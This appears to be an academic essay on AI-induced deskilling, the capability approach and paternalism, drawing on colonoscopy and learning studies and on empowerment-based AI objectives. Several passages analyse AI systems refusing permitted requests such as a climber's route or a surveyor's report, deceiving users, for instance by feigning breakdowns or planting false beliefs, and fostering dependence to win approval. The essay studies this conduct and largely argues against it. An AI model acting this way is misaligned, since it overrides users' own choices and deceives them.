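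Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before using AI | While using AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
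| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they started using it.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. Six of the 13 doctors had lower detection rates at the end than at the start, five had higher rates, and two hardly changed. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. By then, the less experienced doctors as a group had been in the study for another 17 months on average, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range allows for a modest decline, but not one as large as in Poland, where the figure was 0.69.

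Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided examinations while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues waited until the software was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who is used to the software's markers may look around less even when there are none.

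If that is what happened, the Polish doctors still had the capability to find the polyps, and only the functioning had declined. Detection rates can't distinguish the two, just as turnout can't show whether people are able to vote. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose doctor missed a polyp, but it matters to the practice argument, which works only if people lose the ability itself.

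AI might even help doctors to build the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better results for doctors who had trained with such software than for doctors who had trained without it. However, the study included only six doctors and used existing records instead of a trial.

### What people noticed, and what they preferred

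Whether people notice the loss matters to a soft paternalist. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't perceive that they had learned less. The programmers who used AI seem to have had some idea, since they rated their own learning lower than the other programmers rated theirs, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they said so after the quiz, and may have realized it only from taking the quiz.

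The American undergraduates judged the effect of AI fairly well. Those who had used it gave estimates close to the measured gain in their scores, while those who hadn't used it expected too large a gain. Most students named both a way AI helps learning in general and a way it harms it. Pedersen and colleagues tracked what the doctors detected but not what they thought of their own skill, so we can't tell whether the six whose detection rates fell noticed the decline.

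A government also can't assume that its citizens are losing skills on a large scale. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) concludes that we can't tell from existing measurements whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population, because records of how people use AI don't show whether they could do the same work alone, and the experiments that test this cover narrow groups and settings. Fan proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to independent tests.

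Suppose researchers carried out that programme for ten years and found that programmers who rely on AI lose half of their ability to debug. A programmer who had believed she could go back to working alone whenever she liked would learn from the results that she was wrong, and she might start practising. But she might also decide that she never enjoyed debugging, that the assistant does it well enough, and that she would rather leave work at five and see her children. The researchers know more than she does about how fast the skill fades, but they haven't measured how much it is worth to her, and they couldn't find that out by studying more programmers.

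Some of Shen and Tamkin's volunteers clearly preferred the help. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer instructions. This supports the premise that some competent adults will choose not to practise. But it is weak evidence of how much they value the skill, because they were being paid to finish tasks with a software library they might never use again.

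All these studies also test people unaided, so they measure something closer to internal than to combined capability. A programmer who can't debug without an assistant but always has a good one may be able to build more than she could before. Her unaided score matters if the assistant could fail or disappear, or if she has to catch its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin stress this last need, particularly where safety depends on the code. An employer could reasonably require her to stay in practice for the sake of the people who rely on her code.

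## What follows for AI systems that promote capabilities

Suppose a building surveyor who has written her own reports for fifteen years asks an AI assistant to turn her inspection notes into a report for a house buyer. If the assistant writes her reports from now on, she will inspect more houses, but in a few years she may be unable to write one herself. A company that wants its assistant to promote people's capabilities has to decide whether this counts as a success. If it doesn't, the company must also decide what the assistant may do about it when the surveyor has asked only for a report.

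### Two applications of the capability approach to AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to work out when an AI system benefits somebody. They write a person's functionings as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for her resources, s for the conditions of her society, c for her personal characteristics and f for the way she uses what she has. An AI system that she can buy is one of her resources, while her ability to read is one of her characteristics. Her freedom consists of every b that she could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them, so it is her capability set.

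London and Heidari ask which of the lives in this set are above a threshold for each basic capability and which are best by her own values, rather than just counting how many lives are open to her. They score each life separately on each of her goals, so she may be unable to rank two lives if one is better for her career and the other for her family. A life is among her best if no other available life is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

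They then set two conditions that any interaction with an AI system must meet. The interaction must leave her at least one life above the thresholds. For each of her best lives, it must also leave her one that is at least as good by her own values.

To benefit a person in a way that matters, an AI system has to improve her access to basic capabilities or improve her best lives. A smart speaker lets people play music without picking up a phone, but London and Heidari call this a weak benefit because it does little to advance most people's plans. On this view, Williams's extra washing powder would be a weak benefit too.

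London and Heidari start their account of paternalism with two friends talking on a subway platform. One is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto a train going the wrong way, and the other pulls her off. They think he is justified because he knows where she wants to go, she doesn't know that this is the wrong train, he has no time to tell her, and a tug on the hand is a small burden compared with a trip in the wrong direction. If any of these four things were false, his paternalism would be unjustified. This is close to soft paternalism, since he overrides only a choice she made in ignorance.

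Someone might install an AI system that monitors an older relative and reports back to him, because he puts her safety above her privacy. If she puts her privacy first, the paternalism is unjustified. London and Heidari are more favourable to software that a person installs before a night out to stop herself sending drunken emails. They count this as justified paternalism, though on Dworkin's definition it is hardly paternalism, because she consented in advance. In general they advise developers to avoid paternalism, partly because a system's estimate of what someone values will often be wrong.

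London and Heidari recognise that people acquire characteristics by practice. Their example is an adult who learns to read a second language by repeating the same activity until the skill becomes part of her. But they hold characteristics fixed at the moment of choice and leave out how actions and capabilities affect each other over a whole life. They do say that the choice of time span is ethically significant.

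It certainly matters for the surveyor. On the first day, the assistant is a new resource, and she can still do everything she could do before. The next day she starts with slightly less skill, and the assistant again takes nothing from her that she had that morning. After a thousand reports, the assistant has met both conditions every time, but she can no longer write a report alone. As long as she has the assistant, she can still produce one, so even comparing the first day with the last might show no loss.

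The model does help describe the company's choice. London and Heidari point out that people can help someone by adding to her resources, improving her characteristics or changing her society, and that choosing among these is always an ethical question. The finished report adds to the surveyor's resources, while a lesson in writing one would improve her characteristics.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, concentrate on conversion factors. They cite an algorithm that American healthcare providers used to predict which patients were at risk. It used healthcare spending as a stand-in for need, and so rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were equally sick. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care. Ratti and Graves therefore want auditors to ask which conversion factors developers assume users have, and how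 the design accounts for them.

They imagine a company that uses AI to choose which patients with diabetes will receive nutritious meals at home. If the developers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the meals may be useless to patients in insecure housing. An audit should catch this. But both of the auditors' questions are about what patients bring to the programme. To account for skills that need practice, the auditors would also have to ask how the programme affects patients over time. Someone who has eaten delivered meals for three years may have forgotten how to plan and cook for herself, which she will need to do if the funding ends.

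### Measuring how many options a person has

Other researchers have tried to train AI systems to promote people's options. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, wanted an assistant that could help people without guessing their goals. They imagine a person in a corridor blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the end, but they wanted one that would move the objects so that she could walk wherever she liked.

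To do this, they rewarded the assistant for the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions can influence which future states come about. Mathematically, it is the maximum mutual information between her actions and the later state of the world:

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here A is what she does and S is the state of the world at the end of the period. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about S, in bits, before seeing what she does, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

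In a world without chance, her actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. If she can reach eight different states, H(S) is highest when she is equally likely to bring about each of them, which gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a machine gives her one of eight prizes at random whichever button she presses, her empowerment is zero, because she has no influence over which prize she gets.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid and an assistant could move them. When the assistant inferred her goal from two candidates and one was right, she always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither was right, she reached her goal only 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on it. With an assistant that maximised her empowerment, she always reached her goal, but took 4.8 steps on average. In a second experiment,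 where real people steered a simulated spacecraft, an assistant using a rougher measure of empowerment also led to more successful landings.

This looks like the standard move in mathematical form, because the assistant opens up possibilities and the person chooses among them. But empowerment doesn't always favour the robot that clears the corridor over the one that carries her. If the second robot takes her wherever she tells it to, her instructions determine where she ends up, and she may have just as much empowerment as if she walked. An assistant that writes any report the surveyor asks for gives her empowerment in the same way. The formula doesn't measure whether she uses her own legs or her own skill.

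### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment also counts options regardless of what they allow a person to do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which this fails badly. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to pursue one. A robot can either make the goals reachable or give her a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about.

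If the robot gives her the board, she can flip one of its seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the robot helps with her goals instead, there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits, because she either reaches one of the four goals at one of the three steps or reaches none. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore give her the switches, even though they prevent her from reaching any of her goals and helping her would let her reach whichever one she chose.

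The same problem arises in the example of the supermarket with 1,200 combinations of powder and softener. It doesn't refute Carter, who needn't think that freedom is the only thing of value. But if an AI system maximises a single number, other values count only if its designers add them.

One repair is to train an assistant to help people reach states they might want instead of every possible state, as Vivek Myers and colleagues do in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). The assistant uses what a person is doing now to learn which states she may want to reach, without a separate model of what she values. This should deal with the useless switches. It is less clear how it would deal with an ability that someone isn't using today but will want later.

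In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define a person's power by the goals she could attain, inspired by Sen's approach. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. They raise each probability to an exponent greater than 1, add up the results and take the logarithm. With their suggested exponent of 2 and no delay, a person who could certainly attain any of eight goals has log₂ 8, or 3 bits of power. If she had a 50% chance of attaining each, she would have log₂ (8 × 0.5²), or 1 bit. Four certain goals would give her 2 bits, so a few reliable opportunities can be worth more than many doubtful ones. This captures much of what Robeyns meant by a robust opportunity.

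Each goal counts equally, however trivial or important. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world satisfy at least one goal, and they suggest drawing up the goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general. That avoids relying on a philosopher's list, but somebody still has to decide where one goal ends and another begins. If the designers list reading a lease and reading a medicine label separately but treat surfing as one goal, they have favoured literacy without saying that it matters more. Heitzig, who has a rival measure to propose, also co-wrote the paper with the switches example. That paper doesn't claim that any of the measures it compares would be a safe objective for an AI system by itself.

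### Aiming at capabilities can make an assistant paternalist

Heitzig and Potham work out how a system with their objective would probably behave, and some of the results are reassuring. Because people give mistaken orders, the system would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. If a person gave the wrong order 10% of the time and delay did her little harm, it would ask once more and then obey. A soft paternalist does roughly the same for the man at the damaged bridge.

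The system would also avoid offering too many options, because a person who struggles with a long menu may become less likely to attain any particular goal. In one simple case, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably she picks the option that serves her goal. She would get nineteen options at β = 3 but only six at β = 2. Most people would be glad of a shorter menu, but she might reasonably ask to see the full list if the system withholds thirteen options because it expects her to choose badly.

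Self-harm is a harder case. If someone asked for the means to do something dangerous, the system would compare the power she would gain now with the power she might lose later. Heitzig and Potham expect it to provide the means only if it believed she would most probably not harm herself. Suppose an experienced climber who understands and accepts the risk asks for help planning a route without ropes. The system refuses because an injury would leave her able to attain fewer goals, even though climbing is what she most wants to do.

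This is paternalist on Shiffrin's definition, because the system's designers have substituted their judgement for hers on a matter that is hers to control. If the system also kept her from getting to the cliff, it would be paternalist on the narrow definition too. Yet it would have aimed only at capabilities, since its actions wouldn't have been meant to make her live in any particular way or depended on any judgement about whether climbing is worthwhile.

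Heitzig and Potham also say the system might give people false beliefs about one another if true ones would lead them to cooperate less and achieve less. On Dworkin's definition, this would be paternalist if the system aimed to benefit the people it deceived. Heitzig and Potham's predictions come from theory, and they don't formally analyze this case or self-harm. But the predictions are enough to show that an objective made up only of capabilities doesn't contain a rule against overruling people.

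### How far ahead should the system look?

Whether such a system gives weight to practice depends on its time horizon. Suppose the baker from the earlier example, whose Norwegian fades, installs an app to interpret her telephone calls and stops speaking Norwegian the same day. In the original model, she drops below the required 20 points in week 14.

A system that predicts what the baker will score unaided after ten weeks gets about 24 points, which is still enough, so it registers no loss of capability. If it looks twenty weeks ahead, with the same baker and the same app, it gets about 14 points and does register a loss.

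Du and colleagues let the designer choose the length of the period. Heitzig and Potham use discount rates instead, so the future matters less the further away it is. If each week counts for 90% as much as the week before, what the baker can do in week 20 has 12% of the weight of what she can do today. If each week counts for 99% as much, it has 82% of the weight. The designer's choice of this weekly percentage largely decides how much her Norwegian matters.

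The designer also has to decide whether to predict what the baker *will* do or consider everything she *could* do. Empowerment measured from today considers everything she could do, because it takes a maximum over her possible actions. She could go to the conversation group during the next twenty weeks, and if she went often enough, she would still speak Norwegian in week 20. By this measure, she has lost nothing by using the app as long as the group stays open. This is the whole-life reply again, and the designer can't use mathematics to decide whether to accept it. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power relies on a model of how people actually pursue their goals, so it would fall if the model predicted that the baker would keep putting off her practice.

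A longer horizon gives the system a reason to keep the baker in practice, but not to ask her first. If pretending to be out of order every Tuesday, so that she had to make her own calls, would raise her future score, the objective would favour it. This is worse than the friend who won't help with the shelves, because the baker doesn't know that anyone is refusing. The designer can forbid such tricks, but then the prohibition protects her, and the aim of promoting her capabilities made that prohibition necessary.

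### Capability with the assistant and without it

So far the system has measured what the baker can do unaided. One might object that this is like measuring a cyclist's mobility without her bicycle. A combined capability includes outside conditions, and the app is one of them. With the app, she can deal with the hospital in Norwegian even if she remembers none of the language. Her combined capability may therefore rise while her internal capability falls.

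Suppose that the app lets her bring about any of 64 outcomes over the telephone, where she could once manage eight by herself. If she stops practising, she will eventually manage only two alone. In bits:

| | App working | App not working |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps practising | 6 | 3 |
| She stops practising | 6 | 1 |

Her practice makes no difference to the total while the app works, so its effect on the average depends on how often the app fails. If the app works on 99 days out of 100, she averages 5.97 bits with practice and 5.95 without. A system that maximised this average would have almost no reason to encourage her to practise, and an hour a week seems a lot of time for 0.02 bits. If the app worked only half the time, the difference would be one bit.

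An average can hide a rare bad day, which may be the day the hospital rings. Heitzig and Potham give bad outcomes more weight. With the simplest settings of their formula, the system averages 2^(−bits) instead of bits and converts the result back. At 99% reliability, this gives about 5.90 bits with practice and 5.61 without, so the benefit of practising is roughly fifteen times as large as with a plain average. A theorist who sets a threshold, such as Nussbaum, might be more demanding still. If the threshold were 2 bits, only the baker who stopped practising would fall below it when the app failed.

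Even an app without faults can be unreliable, since the company might raise its price or withdraw it, or the baker might lose a job that came with a subscription. In Wolff and de-Shalit's terms, her functioning isn't secure. Making her access more secure may then be a better remedy than making her practise. A version that works offline would help, and so would a hospital interpreter she could call when the app was down. Another remedy, which Heitzig and Potham suggest, is to make the system plan as though there were a small chance that it would start acting at random or even against people's power. It would then have a reason to reduce people's dependence on it.

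Secure access to the app won't help the baker if it makes a mistake she can't detect. London and Heidari observe that when people rely on an AI system for something important, its flaws begin to affect how well they can live. If the app tells the baker to take a medicine twice a day when the doctor said twice a week, she needs enough Norwegian, or enough common sense about medicine, to suspect that something is wrong. So she needs some internal capability to have the combined one, though it may be much less than she would need without the app.

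An AI assistant is a poor substitute for a person's own practical reason. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The patterns that worried them included conversations in which the assistant wrote an entire personal message on a matter of values and the user apparently sent it word for word. A man who asks an assistant how to phrase an apology is using a tool. If he also lets it decide whether he ought to apologise, it doesn't give him more control over his life, because he has handed over the judgement that would have made the decision his.

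People may not object to this. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them in such ways. A company that trained its assistant to win approval might therefore encourage the habit. But the company can't tell from a high rating for one answer what a person thinks of depending on such answers for years, and she may never have considered it.

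### Four ways to respond to the surveyor

When the surveyor asks for her finished report, the assistant could follow any of four policies. It could write the report. It could write the report and offer to teach her, perhaps by explaining how it organised her notes. It could teach her only if she has asked it to, and otherwise write the report. Or it could decline to write the report and teach her instead.

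| Policy | Paternalist on the narrow definition? | On Dworkin's definition? | On Shiffrin's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it | No | No | No |
| Write it and offer to teach | No | No | No, unless she has asked it not to offer |
| Teach only if she has asked for that | No | No | No |
| Decline and teach | Only if she has a right to the report | Unclear | Yes, if the aim is to keep her in practice |

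She has a serious complaint only if the assistant's policy is to decline. Even then, she may not have one on the narrow definition, because she can still write the report herself or use another company's assistant. Her case is better if she has paid for a service that promised finished reports, or if her firm allows no other assistant. Under Dworkin's definition, much depends on how the assistant refuses. If it tells her that it can't write reports when it can, it is deceiving her for her own good.

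Shiffrin's definition of paternalism depends on motive. When software refuses a request, the motive that counts is most naturally that of the people who decided how it should behave. If they made it decline because they think surveyors ought to stay in practice, they have substituted their judgement for the surveyor's. This is still true if they gave the system a general objective and it worked out the refusal itself, because they chose the objective.

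They also have fewer innocent explanations than the friend with the shelves. A company that finds finished reports too expensive to produce has a reason to charge for them or limit their number, but hardly a reason to offer a long lesson instead.

London and Heidari's test leads to the same conclusion. Paternalism is unjustified if there was a way to give the person the information and let her choose. There was no time to do that on the subway platform, but the assistant can tell the surveyor in one sentence that people who stop writing reports may get worse at writing them, and she can read this before deciding. So even if the assistant is right about the risk and about what she values, it isn't justified in deciding for her.

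Some refusals have nothing to do with the user's own good. A professional body might require surveyors to write their own conclusions, because house buyers rely on them and an assistant that has never seen the house may miss something. An assistant that refuses to write the conclusions for that reason is protecting the buyers. A school that makes an assistant give pupils hints instead of answers isn't practising hard paternalism either, because the pupils are children, but it would be a mistake to make that design the rule for everyone.

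Writing the report without comment respects her request, and in one sense it promotes her capabilities, since she can now have a report whenever she wants one. But it doesn't help her if she is losing her skill without realising it. As the Turkish students showed, people who use AI may not notice that they have learned less. A company that cares about capabilities has a reason to address this, and offering to teach her interferes very little, because it gives her an option and some information, and she gets the finished report either way.

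Teaching only on request interferes even less. A study mode that she can switch on and off would work this way, because by switching it on she tells the assistant that she wants to do more of the writing herself. The assistant can then hold back help without being paternalist, as the clerk did when the shepherd asked him to wait. But if her manager switches it on and she can't switch it off, the choice is the manager's. He may have a good reason, such as wanting at least one person in the office who can check the assistant's work. If he does it only because he thinks it will do her good, Shiffrin would call him paternalist.

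A study mode is useless to someone who doesn't know that she has a reason to use it, which is the main argument for combining it with an occasional offer. The assistant can write what the surveyor asks for, mention once that she might lose the skill, and tell her how to switch on the study mode. It doesn't have to repeat the offer with every report. If she replies that she never liked writing reports and would rather be home by six, she has told the assistant something that a measure of her empowerment would not include, and it should write the next report without bringing the matter up.
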